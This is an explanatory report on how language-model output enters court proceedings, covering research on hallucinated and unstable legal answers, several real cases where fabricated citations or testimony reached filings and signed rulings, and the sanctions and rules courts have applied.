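# Language Models in Court: Governing Their Use in Judicial Fact-Finding and Reasoning

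## How courts decide cases, and where a language model can enter

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that answers a written prompt by generating likely text. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on language models, as do most of the AI research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. Since late 2022, lawyers, people representing themselves, expert witnesses and judges have all used these programs in live cases, and some of the output ends up in court decisions. Part of it is false in ways a busy reader can easily miss. For example, a model can produce a judgment that no court ever gave, with plausible party names, a date and a quotation.

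Courts and rule-making bodies in many countries are now deciding who must check model output before a court relies on it, when it may count as evidence, whether judges may use it in their own work, and whether anyone must tell the parties about its use. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in which detection software put the AI-generated share at roughly 1% in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages. More than 60% of the 112 federal judges who answered a recent survey also reported using at least one AI tool.

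### What a court does with a dispute

In an invented case, a bakery pays a refrigeration company to maintain its cold room, under a contract that requires the company to repair faults "promptly" after notice. The cold room fails on a Friday night. The owner emails the company, a technician comes on Monday afternoon, and by then $40,000 worth of butter and dough has gone warm. The bakery sues. The company answers that it had no notice until Monday morning, that a Monday visit was prompt, and that much of the stock was still usable.

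The parties disagree partly about what happened, such as when the email arrived, how warm the room got and whether the butter had spoiled. The fact-finder settles those questions. This is the jury or, in a trial without one (a bench trial), the judge. What "promptly" requires of a repairer is a question about the contract's meaning, which US judges usually treat as a matter of law unless the wording is ambiguous. They answer it using the text, statutes and precedent, meaning what courts decided in similar earlier cases.

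Anyone can look up the law, but the facts of a case have to come from the record, which U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines as the official account of the proceedings, including the pleadings, evidence and exhibits. Here the record might include the email, the company's server log, a photograph of the thermometer and a transcript of what the technician said under oath. It would not include what the judge already knows about butter.

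The evidence often does not settle a disputed fact, but the judge must still decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses. In most civil cases the plaintiff must show that a disputed fact is more likely true than not; in a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. So if the evidence on whether the email arrived on Saturday is evenly balanced, the bakery loses that point. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, identify this as a pitfall for automated decision-making, because a system that picks the likelier-sounding story on weak evidence has not applied the burden of proof.

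Evidence is admissible if the fact-finder may consider it. Suppose the owner testifies that a neighbor told her the company's vans sat idle all Saturday. That is hearsay, a second-hand statement, and a judge would normally exclude it, partly because the company cannot question the neighbor. The fact-finder decides how much weight to give admitted evidence. The thermometer photograph may be admissible but carry little weight if nobody can say when the owner took it.

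The objection to hearsay reflects how common-law courts (those in English-derived systems, including the American one) rely mainly on the opposing party to catch mistakes. Each side sees what the other offers, can demand the documents behind it, can question the witnesses, and has a financial reason to find flaws. A judge with a few hundred other cases has much less reason to ask for the server log than the refrigeration company does.

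An appeals court works from the trial record and takes no new testimony. It decides questions of law without deferring to the trial judge, but in US federal courts it will overturn a judge's finding of fact only if the finding is clearly wrong. A factual mistake that nobody challenges at trial therefore has a good chance of surviving an appeal. The appeals court also depends on the trial judge's written opinion to understand why the judge reached that decision. Linna and Linna treat this kind of explanation as a basic condition of a legitimate decision, since the parties and the public must be able to scrutinize each step.

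### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model is a large set of numbers, tuned during training, that make some continuations more probable than others. It contains no list of real cases, and it doesn't consult sources unless someone has attached a search tool.

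Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its probabilities fit a vast collection of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model to follow instructions and answer questions well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues traced the facts that models invent to both stages.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining starts from the task of judging whether a plausible statement is true or false. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They proved that the model's rate of generating false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, less some correction terms that are usually small. Where the training text offers no pattern separating true statements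 from false ones, the classifier does badly, so the model will generate falsehoods even if every sentence it trained on was correct. In their example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model straight after pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The citation "995 F.2d 348" directs a reader to page 348 of volume 995 in a series of federal appeals decisions. A language model can easily reproduce this regular format, but the numbers depend only on the order in which a publisher printed the decisions, so they cannot be worked out from the case itself. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives this citation as an example of a mismatch, in which the generated text attached it to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The researchers gave 92 legal drafting prompts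 to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched in this way. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures are minimums, because the check did not count real cases cited for things they do not hold.

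Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune their models to these tests end up with models that guess.

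A legal test from October 2026 shows that the tendency is still strong. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from US court opinions in which a judge cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The models had to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most of the six were small, cheap models, and Demir ran them on low reasoning settings. The strongest systems may well do better, but lawyers and litigants also use cheap models.

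The same prompt can also produce different answers. Usually this is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A user with technical access can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the likeliest token, but the output often still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the provider's servers are. The servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round at each step, the order affects the total. (If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.) A tiny rounding difference can occasionally change which token is chosen, and everything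 after that token builds on it. Engineers can remove this source of variation, but an ordinary user can't tell whether the provider has done so.

On legal questions, the variation can change which party a model says should win. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) briefly summarized 500 federal appeals that judges had decided two to one, including both sides' best arguments, and asked three models 20 times, at temperature zero, which party should win. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same considerations differently from one run to the next. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to the conduct of Judge James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed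 from the bench after he settled a child custody question with a coin toss.

Those models are now old, and the questions were deliberately hard, but the instability hasn't gone away, and it also affects more routine work. In an experiment from *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, with identical settings at temperature zero. The two runs divided only 30 of the 50 judgments into the same issues.

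### Tools that retrieve documents first

Legal publishers have responded to invented cases with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real judgments and statutes and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with links to them.

This is an improvement mainly because the cited case will now usually exist and the reader can open it. The search may still return the wrong passages, or the model may misstate the right ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of the commercial tools, using just over 200 queries. It counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. According to Demir's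 summary, the commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in a separate study.

More recent tests show improvement only in the best systems. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested every combination of two search methods and four models on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The newest model was GPT-5, from 2025. The best combination made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. The worst did so in nearly half of its answers. The systems did particularly badly on questions that contained a false assumption, which they often accepted instead of rejecting.

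The errors that remain after retrieval are arguably harder to spot than the ones it removes. Searching for an invented case reveals that it does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the point it is cited for. Of 2,203 court matters in a public database of AI citation failures, Demir counts 933 that involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a blog post or a dissenting opinion cannot support a claim that a controlling statute can. Linna and Linna point out that more legal text also will not help a model determine the facts of a dispute, such as whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time.

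### Four routes into a decision

Model output can reach the judgment in the bakery's case through a party's filing, evidence, a chatbot's answer to the judge, or a draft by the judge's staff.

**A party's filing.** The bakery's lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents on "promptly" and pastes one into her brief, the written argument she submits to the court. The brief says an appeals court held in 1994 that a commercial repairer must come within 24 hours, but no such case exists. The existing check is the lawyer's signature, which makes her answerable for what she files. In New York, according to Williams, a signer's duties also bind people without lawyers, and since June 2026 judges may adopt a model rule requiring signers to independently ensure that a filing contains no fabricated cases. The refrigeration company's lawyer provides a second check, because any lawyer will want to read a case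 that damaging. The drawback is that if the filer does not check, the opponent and the court have to do the work.

**Evidence.** The bakery also claims lost sales. Its accountant feeds two years of receipts into a model, gets an estimate of $25,000 and testifies to it as an expert. Expert opinion in US federal courts must satisfy Rule 702. Under the text published by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a standard guide for judges, says the judge should also make sure the expert does not overstate what the method can show. If the judge admits the estimate, the company's lawyer can still challenge its weight in cross-examination, for example by asking whether the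 same receipts and prompt produce $25,000 every time.

**The judge's own query.** While writing the decision, the judge asks a chatbot whether butter is still usable after two days at 15°C, and then what people ordinarily mean by "promptly". The butter question concerns a disputed fact, and the answer comes from outside the record. Courts can accept facts without proof through judicial notice, but only facts that nobody could reasonably dispute, and in federal court a party who asks in time has a right to be heard on it. This procedure protects the company only if the judge recognizes that the query calls for it. Looking up a word feels more innocent, since judges have long consulted dictionaries without telling anyone, and an appeals court can reconsider the meaning of a contract from scratch. But a judge who types "the email arrived on Saturday, so was Monday prompt?" has included a contested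 fact in the prompt, and no opposing lawyer is there to object.

**A draft prepared in chambers.** A law clerk in chambers, the judge's office, gives a model the briefs and the trial transcript and asks for draft findings. In the draft, the technician concedes that the email arrived on Saturday, but he actually conceded only that the company's inbox was working that day. The draft also omits the company's argument that most of the butter was still usable. The only check on the draft before the judge signs the opinion is the clerk's and the judge's own reading. New York's advisory committee on AI says a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Careful readers can catch the false concession by comparing the draft with the transcript. The missing argument is much harder to catch. Williams calls this an error of omission and notes that nothing in the output points to what is absent,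 so the only way to find it is to redo the work. Reading does not always catch even the plainer errors, and in 2025 two US federal judges had to withdraw rulings that contained fabricated material.

The refrigeration company can read the bakery's brief and cross-examine the accountant. But neither party will normally learn about the butter query or the clerk's draft, because these don't go into the record and the parties receive only the signed opinion. An appeals court working from that record might notice a nonexistent case in the opinion, but it could not tell that the finding on the butter came from a chatbot, or that the chatbot might have answered the same question differently an hour later.

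## How fabricated material got into signed rulings

Judges rarely explain how their offices produced a ruling. The two federal judges who withdrew rulings in July 2025 explained theirs only after a senator wrote to them. Their replies are the best available evidence of how model output can get from an assistant's screen onto the docket, the court's official list of filings and orders in a case. Two Georgia appeals document another path, in which a trial judge issued an order that one side's lawyer had drafted.

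### The CorMedix opinion

Shareholders of the drug company CorMedix are suing it, alleging that it lied about one of its products. The company asked Judge Julien Neals, of the federal trial court in New Jersey, to dismiss the lawsuit. On June 30, 2025, an opinion denying that request appeared on the docket.

On July 22 Andrew Lichtman, one of the company's lawyers, sent the judge a letter listing errors in the opinion. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that several quotations, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive", did not appear in the decisions cited for them. The opinion attributed two more to CorMedix and its chief executive, although nobody had alleged that they made those statements. It also got the outcomes of three cases wrong. For example, it described *In re Intelligroup Securities Litigation*, from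 2007, as holding executives answerable for certifications they signed while knowing of serious failures in the company's controls. The court had actually dismissed that suit and declined to infer from the certifications what the executives knew.

All three misdescribed cases concerned scienter, the intent to deceive (or something close to it) that shareholders must show in a securities fraud suit. Each court had ruled for the company, but the opinion described a ruling for the shareholders. These errors supported the opinion's result and made the law look more favorable to shareholders than it was.

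Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter, saying in a short docket entry that the court had entered it in error. On August 19 he issued a new opinion, which also refused to dismiss the case. By then, lawyers in a different securities suit had cited the first opinion to another court. They agreed to withdraw the citation only after their opponents pointed out some of the errors.

When reporters asked for an explanation in July, Neals's chambers declined to comment. On October 6 Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent him eight questions, including which AI tools the staff had used, what had caused each misstatement and why the original opinion was no longer public (Grassley, 2025). Neals (2025) answered on October 20 in a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's central support agency, which passed it on.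 He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke both the law school's rules and the judge's own policy, which he had until then communicated only orally. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but this early draft went onto the docket without that review.

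That account explains the false case quotations and the reversed outcomes well enough. It doesn't explain the two invented statements by CorMedix as well, because what a defendant told investors is a fact about the case, not legal research. Perhaps the intern asked ChatGPT for more than research, or pasted in whole paragraphs it had written. Neals did not go through the errors one by one, though Grassley had asked him to, and he did not say whether he had read the draft himself.

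Neals said that his ban on using generative AI to research or draft opinions is now in writing and covers all clerks and interns, and that he has strengthened the review of each opinion. The stronger review probably matters more, since the intern had broken a ban that already existed. Grassley also complained that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote, which acknowledges that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention false quotations or ChatGPT, so a reader of the new opinion alone would not learn what had gone wrong.

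### The Mississippi restraining order

Mississippi's House Bill 1193, passed in 2025, restricts diversity programs, training and course content in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and several organizations sued to stop it. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks an action until the court can consider the case properly.

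The order got basic facts of the case wrong. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), it named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the suit, including the Mississippi Library Association and a student union, and two defendants nobody had sued. It claimed without evidence that three universities had already canceled programs because of the law. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory", "institutional bias" and other phrases that do not appear in it. It also relied on declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from four people who do not appear in the record.

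The state's lawyers noticed within two days and asked the judge to correct the order. On July 23 he replaced it with a version that carried the original date, and removed the first one from public view. When the state asked him to put the original back, he refused, calling the errors "clerical" and saying that no further explanation was warranted. A month later, in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer whose brief cited nonexistent authorities to explain under oath how that had happened. Grassley (2025), in a letter also dated October 6, asked Wingate how the two situations differed.

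Wingate (2025) replied on October 21 that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI service that answers questions by searching the web, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, someone had posted an early draft without the normal review. Wingate explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to errors in the core legal reasoning.

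Both parts of this explanation have problems. The docket lists the parties, so a tool that only summarized it should not have added 11 plaintiffs. The extra names included organizations that might plausibly have sued, and the phrases attributed to the law were typical of debates about such laws. A program that generates likely text would be expected to make these errors, which suggests that the clerk relied on the tool for more than a summary. The replacement order also still contained a fabricated precedent, a federal appeals decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and an invented precedent is a defect in the legal reasoning.

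*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) recounts that the news site Mississippi Today questioned the *Cousins* citation in July 2025. The citation was still in the order 15 months later, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, ruled on the case. The state's motion had identified other errors in the order but apparently missed the fake case. The errors Grassley lists from the motion concern parties, quotations from the law, unsupported facts and the four unknown witnesses.

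On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction that Wingate had entered after the restraining order, and sent the case to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The fabrications were one reason for the decision, and the panel also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate. Arrington reports that the state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

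By the time of his letter, Wingate had made two changes in his chambers. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would have caught *Cousins*, because staff would have found no such case to print. It would not have caught most of the errors in the original order, which someone could find only by comparing the draft with the complaint, the text of the law and the evidence. The second clerk might make that comparison, but Wingate does not specify that the review includes it.

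The two judges' letters, dated a day apart, describe their normal review in nearly the same sentences, including the remark that the draft "should have never been docketed". The shared wording may come from a common template. It doesn't suggest that either judge was lying, but it makes the letters weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be for the claim that thorough review is standard and both rulings merely slipped past it. The replacement order is the best test of that claim, because by then the state had complained in public and Wingate's staff knew that the first version was full of errors. The replacement still cited a nonexistent case.

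### Orders drafted by one side's lawyer

In many American trial courts, a lawyer for one side writes a proposed order for the judge to edit and sign. This saves the judge a lot of time, but it also means the lawyer's citations can end up in the signed order.

That appears to be what happened in a Georgia divorce. The husband told the court he couldn't find his wife, so he notified her of the case by publishing a notice. The court granted the divorce in July 2022. The wife had moved to Texas. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

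On appeal, the wife pointed out that the order cited two fake cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals noted that the order was purportedly prepared by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Her appeal brief did not address the wife's point, and 11 of its 15 citations were to invented cases or irrelevant real ones. She cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. On June 30, 2025, the court threw out the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow.

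The judges suspected a chatbot but made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order. *Shahid* is therefore a confirmed example of a ruling that relied on fabricated law, though AI is only the probable cause.

The Georgia Supreme Court's more recent *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) leaves no such doubt. Payne, sentenced to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to write the state's briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and did not check the citations. On September 12, 2025, the trial court denied the request in an order that was largely her work. Nine of the citations the Supreme Court later listed were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

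In this case the appeals court found the problem itself. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked Leslie about the citations at oral argument in March 2026, six months after the order. She replied that she did not believe her version of the order had included them. Within two weeks she admitted in a sworn statement that she had used AI, and she identified 12 more bad citations in her trial court briefs. In May the Supreme Court vacated the order and suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months. It told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared, and it urged trial judges to consider possible AI use when they review proposed orders. The district attorney promised a new office policy on AI. The opinion records no change in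 the trial judge's practice.

In both Georgia cases, the fabricated law was in the lawyer's briefs before it reached an order. The opposing lawyer or the judge could have looked up the cited cases then, but as far as the two opinions show, nobody did so in time. The courts punished the lawyers, but the orders took effect only because a judge issued them.

### Who caught the errors, and how

No trial court caught its own mistake in any of these four cases. Opposing parties reported the errors in CorMedix, Mississippi and *Shahid*, and the Georgia Supreme Court found the ones in *Payne*. A news site also found the fake precedent that remained in the Mississippi order.

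The errors were easy to prove once someone checked. Mississippi's lawyers knew who had sued the state and could compare the order's quotations with the law. CorMedix knew what its chief executive was accused of saying. A search of a legal database was enough to expose the invented cases. Reversed outcomes take more work because someone has to read the cited case. Lichtman's letter came three weeks after the opinion, compared with two days for the state's motion, but this compares only two legal teams, and the delay could have other causes.

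After the judges' letters became public, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advised litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, since this costs less than an appeal. This is good advice, but it relies on the loser to catch the court's errors. Some losers have no lawyer or have run out of money, and a lawyer who will appear before the same judge for years may hesitate to accuse that judge of citing fake cases. Lichtman was careful in his letter to describe the errors without asking Neals to reconsider the ruling. Winners have even less reason to speak up, and in *Shahid* the winner's lawyer defended the faulty order with more fake citations.

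The wife in *Shahid* appealed without providing a transcript of the hearing. Georgia appeals courts generally presume that a trial court followed the law, and without a transcript they normally won't review its factual rulings. The Court of Appeals held that the two fictitious cases overcame the presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. If a chatbot had instead supplied real cases and a one-sided account of the husband's efforts to find her, the problem would have been harder to see, and she might well have lost the appeal.

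The judges also faced less pressure to explain than lawyers do. Leslie had days to file a sworn account. Neals and Wingate explained themselves in unsworn letters about three months after withdrawing their rulings, and only because Grassley asked. A press report had already quoted an unnamed source blaming AI for the CorMedix errors, but neither judge had confirmed using it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes him commending both judges for acknowledging their mistakes.

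### Influence that leaves no false citation

Nobody knows how many other rulings contain fabricated material. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described interim guidance on AI that it had circulated on July 31, 2025, after both withdrawals. It acknowledged that it does not systematically track even the incidents in which judges act against suspected AI errors in lawyers' filings, and it gave no count of affected rulings. Four cases are few, given that most judges in the survey described earlier use AI tools. Chambers may usually check well, or few people may be looking for fabricated material in rulings.

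These cases are even less informative about model output that changes a ruling without adding anything false to it. If the New Jersey intern's research had included only real cases, correctly described, but left out the strongest decisions in the company's favor, Lichtman could have complained that the judge overlooked them, as losing lawyers often do. But he would have had no reason to suspect ChatGPT, and the judge would have had no reason to question his intern.

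The same problem affects any estimate of whether staff obey AI policies. Errors in the output led Neals to discover that his intern had broken his chambers' ban on AI. An assistant in another chambers who broke the same rule but got accurate research would probably still be using AI undetected.

It is also unclear how much the known fabrications mattered. Neals reached the same result in his second opinion, perhaps because the reversed cases made no difference, or perhaps because people revising a draft often keep its conclusion. He did not explain whether his staff redid the research or repaired what they had. Grassley had asked both judges to identify each tool's version and describe precisely how staff used it. They named ChatGPT and Perplexity but gave no versions or prompts, so an outsider can't separate the model's contribution from the clerk's or the judge's.

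None of this establishes that hidden influence is common or that it makes rulings worse. Human clerks also overlook arguments and misread cases, and these four cases provide no comparison with opinions drafted without AI. They do suggest that fabricated citations are a poor measure of AI use in chambers, and the measure is likely to get worse. In the drafting tests described earlier, later ChatGPT models got far fewer citations wrong than the first ones did, and research tools that retrieve real cases reduce fabrication further. As tools improve, rulings that cite nonexistent cases should become rarer, possibly even while chambers rely on models more.

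## Checking what lawyers and litigants file

In both Georgia cases, the invented precedents first reached the judge in papers a lawyer had signed. Since chatbots appeared, judges have mostly relied on the same rules that courts had long used to punish false filings.

### What a signature already promises

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule for filings in federal civil lawsuits. Anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as they know, evidence supports the factual claims and existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal ones. A party who wants a penalty must show the signer its request and wait 21 days. The signer can avoid the penalty by withdrawing or correcting the filing in that time. The judge can also act without a party's request by ordering the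 signer to explain why a penalty would be wrong, which lawyers call an order to show cause.

Whoever signs a filing is also responsible for work in it that other people did. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a lawyer named Millan who bought a brief from a freelance lawyer through an online service and filed it without checking it. The judge fined him $1,500 and made him report himself to the disciplinary boards of two states.

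Rule 11 applies only to civil cases in federal trial courts. Federal appeals courts can discipline a lawyer under a separate rule, 46(c), for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". As Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explained in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, they also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, which needs no written rule. Courts can fine or jail someone for contempt if that person obstructs or defies them. A lawyer can also lose her license for breaking professional conduct rules. These rules forbid knowingly making false statements to a court. A lawyer who believed the chatbot has arguably not done that, but the rules also require competence and proper supervision of assistants.

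A court can usually apply these rules without determining the source of an error. In December 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $7,500 over fabricated quotations, reasoning that he was responsible for the brief whether or not he had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025).

### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began as a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca in a New York federal court. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss it. The plaintiff's lawyers had a research subscription with limited coverage of federal cases, so one of them used ChatGPT to research their brief opposing dismissal. Elrod counts seven nonexistent cases in the brief. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named a real appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as one of the judges who decided it.

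Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find the cases, so the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce them. The lawyer went back to ChatGPT instead of a law library and filed the text it generated. Castel called the text's legal analysis "gibberish". At a hearing, the lawyer told him, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases" (Neumeister, 2023, *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*).

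In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because they stood by the invented cases after the airline and the court questioned them. Later courts have followed the same pattern. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

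### State v. Sandoval

A New Mexico murder appeal shows that checking citations isn't enough. Oscar Renee Sandoval is serving a life sentence for killing the mother of his children. His appeal lawyer, Stephen Aarons, asked ChatGPT to summarize a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons told the New Mexico Supreme Court in August 2026 he had expected the summary to be "bulletproof".

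The brief he filed described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to real people. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which quotes the court's order, reports that the brief falsely had Danny Stanton saying that Sandoval had threatened him, Linda Stanton describing those threats, and Mariah Chavez describing the shooter's clothes and appearance. The brief also misstated two of the court's own precedents.

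The trial transcript was never altered, but it may run to thousands of pages, and appeals judges depend on the briefs to find their way through it. If the judges had trusted this brief, they could have ruled on Sandoval's life sentence using statements that nobody made under oath. Searching a legal database would not have revealed them.

The opposing side is also a weaker check on invented facts than it seems. In the CorMedix opinion, all three reversed cases favored the side that won. Here, the invented threats made Aarons's own client look worse, so the prosecution had little reason to complain. The client, who was most likely to know that nobody had made those threats, was in prison. Aarons admitted that he had not told Sandoval about the errors or the contempt proceedings.

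Unlike the lawyer in *Mata*, who asked a chatbot for cases it had no means of looking up, Aarons supplied the source material and still got made-up material back. Anyone who attaches the right documents to a prompt therefore still needs to compare the answer with them.

On September 9, 2026, the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings end, struck all the briefs and appointed the public defender's office to start again. The order does not set a precedent. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake, but the justices had concluded that he showed "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client".

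### The English response

The High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that do not exist while representing a homeless man against a London council. One, *El Gendi*, carried the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, Forey drafted an email in reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law center that had hired her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing that AI had written them.

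The second case was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The client had done his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor copied it into a witness statement without checking it. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

The High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments. This duty also covers research done by somebody else. The court expected judges to refer lawyers who cite fake cases to their regulators, and thought a public reprimand would be enough only in exceptional cases. It rejected a tribunal's suggestion that people could reduce the risk by telling the chatbot not to answer when unsure.

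English law on contempt is more lenient than the New Mexico order. A person is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or lacked an honest belief in it, so carelessness is not enough. The judges thought that Forey had either invented the citations or lied about using AI, and that either would be contempt. They still declined to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because it was unclear who had been supervising her. They warned that other lawyers should not expect the same treatment.

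They also conceded that guidance alone had not worked, and the judgment doesn't seem to have stopped the problem either. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October 2026. In November the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to the extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

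### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data and analyzed a download of the list.

Charlotin's list includes a case when a court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that a party relied on material a model had made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions for judicial decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. He does not try to track all fake citations or all AI use in court. The entries include warnings as well as penalties. Of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill found 116 marked as leading to a professional sanction. Where the list gives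 an amount, the median was $3,000. In most of the 587, nobody established which tool the lawyer had used.

The number of US lawyer entries in Charlotin's list rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Growing use of AI is the obvious explanation, but judges have also become more suspicious, and Charlotin's fame probably brings him more tips. We can't tell from the list how much each of these contributed, or calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many bad ones went unnoticed.

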